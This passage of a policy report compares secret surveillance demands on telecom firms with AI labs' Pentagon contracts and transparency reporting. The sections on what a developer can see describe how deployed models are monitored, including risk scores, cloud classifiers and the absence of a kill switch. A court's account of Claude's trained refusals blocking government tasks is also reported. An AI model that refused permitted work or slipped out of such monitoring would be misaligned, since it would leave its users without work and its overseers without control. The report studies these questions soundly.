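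| Telephone companies: bulk records, May 2006 | Obeyed, with a first challenge in 2014 | Contempt | Challenge failed | Snowden leak, June 2013 | 7.0 |
| Yahoo: directives, November 2007 | Refused and went to court | $250,000 a day, doubling weekly | Lost and complied | Redacted ruling in January 2009, name in June 2013 | 5.6 (1.2 to the redacted ruling) |
| Lavabit: encryption keys, summer 2013 | Resisted, then gave up the keys and closed | $5,000 a day | Contempt finding upheld | Court papers, October 2013 | 0.3 |
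| Yahoo: email scanner, 2015 | Reportedly complied | Unknown | Scanned all incoming email | Press leak, October 2016 | About 1.5 |
| AT&T: lawmakers' phones, January 2023 | Obeyed | Contempt and fines | Handed over records | Press report and company letter, November 2025 | 2.8 |
| AT&T: campaign accounts, May 2023 | Questioned the subpoena | Contempt and fines | No records produced | Company letter, October 2025 | 2.4 |
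| Verizon: senators' phones, May 2023 | Obeyed | Contempt and fines | Handed over records for 11 numbers | FBI document, October 2025 | 2.4 |
| Apple: British notice, January 2025 | Withdrew a feature and appealed | A court order to comply | Legality undecided | Press leak, February 2025 | 0.1 (1.8 to official confirmation) |

Leaks exposed five of the ten demands, and a leak also led to the release of Yahoo's name. No company in the table is known to have told the affected customers on its own initiative. The senators found that the end of a gag did not reliably lead to disclosure.

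These ten are a poor sample of secret demands because each became public through a leak, a court case or an official release. The table omits any undisclosed order that a company quietly obeyed, and any undisclosed demand that an agency dropped after a lawyer's phone call. AT&T's question to Smith's office would still be unknown if Grassley had not asked about it. The table can't show how often companies resist. It also understates the usual delay before disclosure, because it leaves out demands that are still secret, some of which may be older than anything listed.

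### Why some companies resisted

Fines explain when companies gave in better than they explain why some resisted and others didn't. Yahoo stopped refusing within days of being threatened with fines in May 2008, and Lavabit gave in after two days of daily fines. But the telephone companies could have challenged the bulk-records orders without risking a fine, and none did for more than seven years. AT&T also helped in 2001 without facing a fine.

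The prospect of immunity might make a company more willing to cooperate. Qwest's reported worry about liability fits this. But AT&T cooperated when its protection from lawsuits was doubtful, and Yahoo fought even though the Protect America Act protected companies that complied. The 2008 law probably matters more for later decisions, because a company that now receives a questionable request knows that Congress has protected companies from their customers' lawsuits after the fact.

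AT&T was a major government contractor, which might explain its eagerness to cooperate. Qwest also wanted government contracts but, by Nacchio's account, refused. An agency can threaten to withhold contracts, but these two cases can't show how often that works.

Founder control is hard to separate from the other explanations. Ladar Levison owned Lavabit and could close it without asking anyone. Yahoo fought the directives when its co-founder Jerry Yang was chief executive, and reportedly accepted the email scanner under Marissa Mayer, an outside hire. But Yahoo had lost that fight by then, which could be reason enough to decide differently. Nacchio refused at the outset even though he had not founded Qwest.

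The best explanation is that someone with legal authority noticed a problem and was willing to act on it. AT&T's responses in January and May 2023 can be compared closely because the same prosecutor's office made the same kind of request both times. AT&T's lawyers recognized that the May subpoena sought campaign accounts. In January, staff saw only ordinary personal numbers and processed the request like the thousand or so other demands that arrive each day.

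Companies also had to be willing to challenge the demands. Elizabeth Banker, who managed the 2008 case inside Yahoo, recalled that the company did not expect publicity for defending its users. This is a participant's account, but the secrecy of the case supports it, since Yahoo could not have counted on public credit. Sprint's lawyers also noticed a problem but decided not to sue.

The number of demands a company rejects is a weak measure of this kind of scrutiny. McAtee told the Senate that AT&T rejects or does not answer, in whole or in part, about a third of the demands it receives. AT&T's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 lists 48,934 such demands, out of a total of 135,842 criminal and civil demands. For 44,208 of the 48,934, the company supplied partial information or none, often because it had nothing that matched. It rejected or challenged the other 4,726, many of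 them because of missing signatures or the wrong type of order.

### How AI labs compare

An AI lab that receives a Section 702 directive is in much the same position as Yahoo in 2008, except that the government can now cite the ruling against Yahoo. The lab could raise its users' constitutional claims, because Yahoo won that right for later companies. It would probably see no more of the government's evidence than Yahoo did.

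An AI lab may be better placed than a telephone company to notice an unusual target, because call records show numbers and times, while chats often reveal who users are and what they do for a living. A lab that receives few demands could also have a lawyer read each one. This advantage would shrink as demands increased, and searching a user's chats to decide whether to object would itself intrude on their privacy.

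Labs have also made more specific public promises about surveillance than the telephone companies had in 2001. Some employees presumably joined because of those promises, and might resign or talk to the press if the lab secretly broke them. Klein could describe AT&T's secret room because technicians had to install and maintain the equipment. Changing a model's safeguards would likewise involve engineers, although changing a few lines of a filter might involve very few.

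A large AI lab could not easily shut down the way Levison's email service did. His was a small business with one owner, whereas Anthropic now has public shareholders, and many other companies have built products on its models.

The government's response to a refusal may be easier to document when the dispute is public. Nacchio's claim of retaliation rests on redacted papers. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), by contrast, quotes the Pentagon's own memorandum, in which it complained about Anthropic's "hostile" public position when it labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A lab that refused a classified demand and then lost a contract might have no comparable document to show a court, and the gag could prevent it from telling anyone else about the connection.

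The kind of demand also affects how much an agency needs a particular company. Only AT&T had AT&T's call records, and only the lab that runs a chatbot has its users' conversations. A lab's refusal is more likely to hold when the agency only wants to use a model, since the agency can often buy a competitor's instead. The surveillance the lab objected to may still go ahead.

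## Use restrictions in government contracts and classified deployments

An agency that buys access to a lab's model accepts the lab's use restrictions or a negotiated version of them, and the contract usually stays private. A lab can therefore keep a published ban on mass domestic surveillance long after the ban no longer has any effect. The table shows five ways this can happen.

| How the ban loses its effect | What happens | Who could tell |
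|---|---|---|
| Exception or amendment | The lab agrees in private, perhaps in a classified document, to something the public text forbids | The people who signed it and a few cleared staff |
| Narrow definition | Government lawyers decide that "surveillance" excludes searching data an agency already holds | Anyone allowed to read their advice |
| Unseen deployment | The agency runs the model where the lab can't watch, and ignores the ban | Agency staff and contractors |
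| Change of supplier | The agency buys a model that comes without the ban | The public, if the agency announces the purchase |
| Data from elsewhere | The agency obtains chats from one lab by order and analyzes them with another company's model | The agency. The first lab knows only about the order |

Only the last of these involves secret legal process. The others depend on an agreement, an interpretation or a purchase, though classification can keep them as secret as a gag order would.

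### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By January 2026, Anthropic's public Usage Policy was a poor guide to what the Pentagon could do with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a separate policy for military work that allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. That policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The public policy stated that Anthropic might agree to different terms with government customers, but it did not disclose the Pentagon's terms.

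In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

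In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the ban on fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable to run them. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The surveillance ban therefore covered some legal activity, so a promise to obey the law could not replace it.

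Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, adding that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

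The public could follow the dispute because it was a failed contract negotiation. No gag order applied, so Amodei could publish the demand and his reasons for refusing it, and officials argued back on social media. The lawsuits then made the private emails public. If Anthropic had received the same demand in a classified order, Amodei could have been prosecuted for publishing that statement. If the two sides had settled on 4 March, the final wording might well have stayed private.

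Michael told the court that during the negotiations in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time when it needed an exception to one of the bans. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. But if his account is accurate, Anthropic could have suspended a ban in a single phone call about a classified operation while the public believed the ban was still in force.

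### Two courts and two definitions

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August.

By then, the government had mostly abandoned its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism, and held that the government had retaliated unlawfully, denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand and misused the statute.

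The other law, passed in 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function, and companies must bring challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

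On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

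Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports more of the court's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that it can't reach into a model once the Pentagon has it. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The majority accepted that the company's intentions were "noble" but held that motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law. It also rejected the free-speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

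The two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the two courts gave accounts of why the Pentagon acted that are hard to reconcile, and they treated Claude's refusals differently. In its California briefs, the government relied heavily on refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

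Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She thought the law did not reach a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading gives developers a reason to keep restrictions out of a model's training. The Pentagon has less reason to object to a restriction that exists only in writing, because it can't make the model refuse an order, but such a restriction also gives the public less protection.

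On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in effect in the meantime.

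### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the clauses and paraphrases other terms. OpenAI argued that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The table compares OpenAI's account with the California court's findings about Anthropic's arrangement.

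| Subject | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Many, with two bans that applied even to lawful uses | "All lawful purposes", with limits that mostly refer to existing law |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information and, since March, no intentional domestic surveillance |
| Intelligence agencies | Have used Claude since 2024 | The Pentagon's own, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement |
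| Where the model runs | On systems that the Pentagon or its contractors control | In the cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Company staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the Pentagon, with cleared safety researchers involved |

Critics first focused on the phrase "all lawful purposes". *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog, raised the same concern about purchased data as Amodei did. It concluded that the clauses OpenAI first published would not stop the Pentagon from using a model to search such data and score every citizen's loyalty.

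They also worried that the Pentagon could loosen its own policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not expand what the Pentagon may do. The published excerpt supports this for autonomous weapons, because it cites a Pentagon directive by its date. But the general clause refers only to "applicable law", without a date, and a court might well read that as the law at the time of use.

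On 2 March, OpenAI announced additions, one of which bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Another says the Pentagon understands this ban to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data it has bought.

The word "intentionally" matters because foreign intelligence collection can pick up Americans' messages without targeting them. In the earlier example, an agency collecting an energy official's chats also receives the official's messages with an American supplier. An analyst could ask a model to summarize everything in the account without intending to monitor the supplier. A later search for the supplier's name would be deliberate, but the government could argue that searching data it already holds is not surveillance. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*,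 a former Pentagon official called the word a "get out of jail free card".

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance to compile dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his objection doesn't rest on his word alone, because the agreement's published clauses don't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring".

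The reference to purchased data is the best evidence that the additions go beyond existing law. Buying such data is generally legal, so a clause that forbids deliberate monitoring with it must restrict some lawful uses. A government lawyer could still argue that the new ban only restates the law, because it opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI would have the better argument on purchased data, but it would have to be willing to press that argument against a major customer.

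The exclusion of the NSA is harder to assess. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it, but Carson doubted that it was in the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, wrote that she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards and that she had no obligation to share contract language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thought only publishing the contract could settle such questions. Even if the exclusion were binding, OpenAI and the NSA could sign a new agreement in secret, and the statement that the NSA would need one would still be true.

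OpenAI mainly replied that the agreement doesn't rely on wording alone. It was confident that the law, the contract, its safety stack and its cleared staff would together prevent mass surveillance of Americans, and it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. It also reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had given the same assurance in February, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

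That assurance depends on what "mass surveillance" means, and American law doesn't define the term. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, gave the example of cameras that film everyone who approaches the Pentagon's doors and compare their faces with those of known terrorists. That is mass surveillance, and it is legal. If the Pentagon uses the term only for illegal programmes, its promise rules out only what the law already prohibits.

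Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit but found its ban almost as unclear. He suggested limiting it to the covert acquisition of bulk data on Americans and leaving the government free to analyze what it already has. This narrower ban would be easier to apply and would allow harmless work such as tracking the spread of a disease. But it would also allow the use that worried Amodei most, an agency buying scattered records and having the model assemble them. Language models are mainly useful for reading and combining information, so a ban that doesn't cover analysis would prevent very little.

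### OpenAI's July principles

On 8 July, OpenAI published principles for its government work. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles also apply to the existing Pentagon agreement. David Kris, who proposed the data proxies described earlier, helped run the process.

The principles define mass domestic surveillance more fully than the contract excerpts do. OpenAI rules out "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people within a government's jurisdiction, along with retaliation against people for exercising their rights. This definition includes analysis, which closes the gap that Wittes would leave open. But an agency that has legal authority to buy and search data, and follows some internal rules, could argue that its work is neither unauthorized nor unconstrained.

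OpenAI also expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into a body of "case law", which it will share within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. Decisions about classified projects might reach only cleared employees. A series of them could therefore change what the principles mean in practice without any edit to the published text or any chance for most of OpenAI's staff to object.

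### What a developer can see

Anthropic told the appeals court that it can't see or technically control a model once the Pentagon deploys it, and that it has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. In the California case, the government offered no evidence against this. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and can't read the prompts. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

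Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the military usage policy a "purely contractual limit" for this reason. Claude might refuse some forbidden tasks because of its training, but otherwise the two bans depended on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them.

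This also weakens an assurance that Anthropic gave during the dispute. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that, to the best of the company's knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Anthropic could know about missions only if the Pentagon or a contractor complained. According to press accounts, it raised the overseas operation, the capture of Venezuela's president in January, with Palantir, the contractor, which suggests how limited its information was.

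OpenAI, by contrast, claims that its deployment lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. The two companies' statements are compatible because they describe different systems. OpenAI runs its safety stack in the cloud and can update its classifiers, so it may well see more than Anthropic could. How much more depends on details it hasn't published, such as whether its staff receive the classifiers' alerts and may read the prompts that triggered them.

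A classifier could detect a request to map the contacts of 10,000 phone numbers, but it could not easily determine whether the numbers belonged to Americans or whether a court had approved the collection. A researcher with a security clearance could ask, but the Pentagon could answer that the researcher had no need to know. If the researcher became convinced that the Pentagon was breaking the contract, secrecy rules would limit what the researcher could tell company executives who lacked clearances. In March, six Democratic senators asked OpenAI and five other companies whether they had any procedure for such warnings (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026).

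OpenAI's control over its safety stack could also become a legal problem. Michael justified Anthropic's designation partly by warning that the company could alter or disable its model during a military operation. Anthropic could not do that, but a company that updates classifiers on a live system might be able to. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, that ability could count as a supply-chain risk whatever the company intended. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's arrangement for now, but it could change its mind if a classifier blocked a use the Pentagon considered lawful.

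In February, OpenAI had offered to do its own checks, but by July it was claiming less. Its July principles allow for work in highly sensitive environments where the company's "visibility may appropriately be limited", and they assign the main responsibility for oversight to public bodies such as courts, auditors and lawmakers. OpenAI still promises not to deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can oversee them, though the oversight need not come from OpenAI itself.

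### How Microsoft found out

A company can miss a forbidden use even on its own commercial cloud. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure service.

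Microsoft opened a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and had followed that rule for more than two decades. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the stored data, because the company promises customers that it will not.

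The rule had an effect once journalists supplied the facts. But the journalists depended on sources who knew about the project, and an American who told a reporter about a classified use of a model would risk prison. The remedy was also limited, since the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to store it with Amazon.

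### Other suppliers and other companies' data

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic in much the same way. Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished the change. Anthropic can now truthfully say that it kept both its bans, but if the Pentagon wants to analyze Americans' data in bulk, it will use another company's model.

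The terms those other companies accepted are mostly unknown. Warner and his colleagues wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft that each had "reportedly" agreed in principle to supply or support military AI under an "any lawful use" standard. The reports are consistent with Hegseth's January order, which applied to all AI contracts. The senators asked each company what enforceable protections against bulk surveillance its contract contained. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab, so some of the others may have similar clauses. Even if the contracts share a standard, outsiders would learn little about the actual limits unless they could read how each contract qualified it.

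Anthropic's surveillance ban doesn't bind an agency that obtains Claude conversations by order and reads them with other software. If that software is another company's model, that company's terms apply, but the company may not know where the text came from. The agency could also run an openly available model on its own computers, where no company could notice the surveillance.

OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA has a similar weakness. As OpenAI describes it, the exclusion limits which agencies may use its services, but not where the data they enter comes from. If the NSA lawfully passed chats to a Pentagon office that isn't an intelligence agency, that office might be able to analyze them with OpenAI's model. The ban on intentional surveillance of Americans would still apply, but its meaning is uncertain.

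### Who should set the limits

OpenAI argues in its principles that accountable governments should make the hard decisions about force and privacy, since nobody elected the companies. Hegseth similarly accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The concern is reasonable, because voters can't remove a lab's executives, who also know less about an operation than the people running it. Another lab might refuse work that most citizens support, for reasons of ideology or profit.

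But a lab that declines to sell its model for one purpose does not have a veto when the buyer has alternatives. Lin noted that both sides agreed the Pentagon could choose another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A restriction comes closer to a veto if the military can't do without one lab's model. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was such a model, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about the other vendors.

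The case for leaving the matter to elected governments also depends on their having decided it, and Congress has not voted on whether an agency may use AI to profile every American from purchased records. The practice is lawful largely because lawmakers wrote the rules when profiling everyone would have taken far too many analysts. As the anonymous writers in Astral Codex Ten argued, the cost of surveillance used to protect people where the law did not, and AI removes that protection. The demand for "all lawful uses" came from a secretary's memorandum, not a statute.

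On surveillance, Amodei's argument is stronger than the Pentagon's, at least until Congress acts. It justifies a company in setting terms for its own product, but those terms are not an adequate substitute for law. A ban in one contract covers one model, and the Pentagon took about seven months to arrange a replacement. OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Warner's group also thought that Congress should set binding limits, and that companies could reasonably insist on their own safeguards in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that harder, because a supplier that insists on safeguards can now lose all its Pentagon business.

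## Transparency reports and what their numbers leave out

Outsiders rarely see a lab's government contracts, but they can see totals for some of the government demands it receives. A company publishes these totals in a transparency report, a periodic count of the demands and its responses. It can give exact numbers for ordinary criminal demands, but for national security letters and FISA demands, US law generally allows only a numeric range, such as 0–249, called a reporting band.

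### From a demand to a number

Suppose a detective wants a fraud suspect's chats and sends OpenAI a subpoena through its online portal for government agencies. OpenAI refuses because it requires a warrant for content. The detective returns with a warrant, and OpenAI finds two accounts and hands over the chats.

Apple's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 explains the company's counting rules in unusual detail. Apple counts a rejected request and its amended version separately, so a single investigation could add two requests to the total. If a request identifies one account by both name and phone number, Apple counts one account. If a search warrant incorporates a court order, Apple usually records only the warrant. OpenAI and Anthropic define their categories but explain their counting less fully, so small differences between the companies' figures may mean little.

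Staff also sort demands into content requests, non-content requests for account details, and emergency requests, which come without legal process. They count national security letters and FISA demands in a separate total.

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 content requests for July to December 2025 and shows that the company disclosed data in response to 62. It does not explain the other 13. OpenAI may have rejected them or had no matching data. AT&T and Apple report rejections separately.

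Transparency reports can understate the reach of reverse warrants. If police asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had entered a certain prompt, the company might have to search millions of users' chats. Its report would show one content request and the few accounts whose data it disclosed.

### Four ways to report secret demands

After the Snowden leaks in June 2013, Facebook (2013) negotiated permission to publish a combined range that included all its national security demands. Microsoft and other companies then sued for permission to publish more. In 2014 the government agreed to let them publish figures on FISA orders, according to Microsoft's *US National Security Orders Report*. Congress passed the current rules in 2015, and *50 U.S.C. § 1874* now offers companies four reporting formats.

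| Frequency | Band width | What the company may separate | Delay | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 1,000 | National security letters, FISA demands for content, FISA orders for other data | 180 days for FISA, none for letters | No major AI developer |
| Twice a year | 500 | The same three groups | The same | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, AT&T |
| Twice a year | 250 | Nothing, only one combined total | None | OpenAI |
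| Once a year | 100 | Nothing, only one combined total | One year | Anthropic |

Every format also lets the company report how many customer selectors the demands targeted, in bands of the same width. The 1,000 format has wider bands than the 500 format, but it allows a company to divide some selectors by the legal power the government used. The statute doesn't require a company to publish anything.

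OpenAI's format allows earlier publication than Anthropic's but is less precise. Anthropic can't publish its total for 2026 until the end of 2027, so a directive it received in January 2026 would stay out of its figures for almost two years.

Companies that use the two wider formats face an extra delay for new products. If the government served its first directive on a new Google service, Google would have to leave that directive out of its report for 540 days. The delay doesn't apply to an improved version of an existing product. It is unclear which rule would cover a chatbot that a company builds into its search engine or messaging app.

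### What the AI developers report

In the table, the numbers in parentheses are requests that led the company to disclose data. The totals for early 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which gives neither outcomes nor a national security band. The rest come from half-yearly reports, including Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests | National security demands |
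|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) | No figure |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) | 0–249 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 | No figure |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 0 | 1 (0) | 0 | 0–99 for 2023 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–99 for 2024 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 | 0–99 for 2024 |

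OpenAI's total rose about elevenfold, from 71 requests in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts and other data from 307. Anthropic received two content requests concerning eight accounts and seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts. OpenAI's table does not include preservation requests.

These numbers are still small for a technology company. Meta received 81,064 requests from US authorities in the first half of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Gag orders accompanied 77.3% of them, or about 62,700. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the equivalent percentage for its own requests, which would show how often a legal ban prevents it from notifying users as promised.

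Anthropic's low count doesn't show that agencies rarely obtain conversations with Claude, because the company encourages them to request data directly from the customer that holds it, where possible. If police get chats from a business that built its app on Claude, the demand may never reach Anthropic. As of its 23 July update, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* listed no report for the first half of 2026.

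Google, Microsoft and Meta make AI products too, but their national security totals don't separate chatbots from other services. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* lists Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus among the products it covers but doesn't mention Meta's AI assistant. In March, Meta postponed its figures for the second half of 2025 when it changed its publication schedule, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

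xAI, whose legal guidelines now call it SpaceXSI, appears to publish no count of government demands at all. xAI's *CCPA Transparency Report* covers requests that users make under California privacy law, including 229,589 downloads of their own account data in 2025.

### What a band hides

OpenAI would report the same band, 0–249, whether it received no national security demands or 249, so an increase from 5 to 245 would not show. Two consecutive reports of that band could cover up to 498 demands in a year, compared with at most 99 under Anthropic's band.

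Reporting in bands hides more about companies that receive few demands. Apple reported that FISA content requests covered 77,500–77,999 accounts in the second half of 2025, so readers know that number to within 1%. A lab that has just started to receive demands would report the first band, which includes zero, so readers couldn't tell how many it had received or whether it had received any.

A change in a report's format might hint that a company has received its first demand. OpenAI's report for late 2025 included a national security figure, which its report for late 2024 did not. OpenAI may have received its first demand in between, or it may just have decided to start using the band. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Twitter, a company is unlikely to win the right to publish an exact number.

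The government can narrow a band by lifting gags. For the second half of 2021, Google reports 11–499 national security letters instead of 0–499, presumably because the FBI later lifted the gags on 11 of them. Google also publishes letters once it is free to. The government has no similar routine for lifting gags on FISA demands, so a lab could not expect its band for directives to narrow in this way.

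### Orders, accounts and people

The number of demands is a poor measure of how many people they affect. The table shows the possible range for the average number of accounts or selectors per FISA content demand, calculated from the ends of the reported bands.

| Company and period | FISA content demands | Accounts or selectors | Average per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, January–June 2025 | 0–499 | 15,000–15,999 | At least 30 |
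| Microsoft, January–June 2023 | 0–499 | 24,000–24,999 | At least 48 |
| Apple, July–December 2025 | 500–999 | 77,500–77,999 | Between 78 and 156 |
| Google, July–December 2023 | 0–499 | 118,000–118,499 | At least 236 |

The true averages could be much higher, but they still wouldn't show the large differences between orders, because an individual FISA order concerns one target and a Section 702 directive can cover any number. A few directives probably cover most of these accounts.

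The counts of requests and accounts can move in opposite directions, so a reader who looks only at requests may wrongly think that surveillance is shrinking. Between the second half of 2018 and the first half of 2019, Google's band for content requests fell from 500–999 to 0–499, while the number of accounts rose from about 63,000 to about 69,500.

OpenAI's reported range for accounts is more useful than its range for demands. It shows that national security demands affected at most 249 OpenAI accounts in the second half of 2025. Even if each account had belonged to a different Section 702 target, OpenAI would have provided data on fewer than 0.1% of the 349,823 targets that ODNI estimated for the year (up 20% from 2024). OpenAI was therefore at most a minor source for the program at that time. Its report does not cover any chats the government collected from Microsoft's Copilot, which also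 uses OpenAI's models, or from a data center.

The number of accounts also doesn't reliably show how many people are affected. Microsoft warns that its figure probably overstates the number of individuals, because one person can have several accounts. A lab's figure could understate it. If an agency targeted a foreign company's account, the lab might count one selector while delivering prompts from thousands of the company's users. The count also leaves out Americans who write to a target.

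Yahoo's reported email scanner is an extreme example of what these numbers leave out. It affected every user, but a report that gives counts in ranges would have reflected only one more demand and perhaps one more selector. Apple's report addresses this problem by stating that Apple "has not received any orders for bulk data".

The government's own figures don't fill these gaps. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly totals for orders and targets, but not a breakdown by company or type of service. Nobody outside the government can work out how many Section 702 targets used a chatbot, or how many had their chats collected.

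### What the reports omit

Transparency reports count demands for user data, so they miss most of the ways a government could affect a developer's promise about a model. Apple's report has 17 categories, including requests to restrict or delete an account, but none for orders to change a product. Apple was still fighting the British notice about iCloud during the period the report covers.

The same gap exists for AI. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. That request is not among the 794 that OpenAI counted for the same half-year, because it did not seek anyone's data. The public knows about it because OpenAI announced it. A secret request to weaken a classifier would be left out of the count for the same reason, and no announcement would tell the public about it.

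The labs' reports also leave out what government customers do with their models. Federal agencies disclose some of this information in inventories of their AI uses. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found more than 400 uses with a named vendor in the inventories for 2025. Of these, 234 involved OpenAI's technology, including Microsoft Copilot, 33 involved Alphabet's products, 26 involved Claude, and three involved xAI or Grok. The inventories name only publicly identified uses, so they don't show what classified systems do. Neither the labs' reports nor the inventories count exceptions to a lab's use restrictions, such as the separate terms that Anthropic gave the Pentagon.

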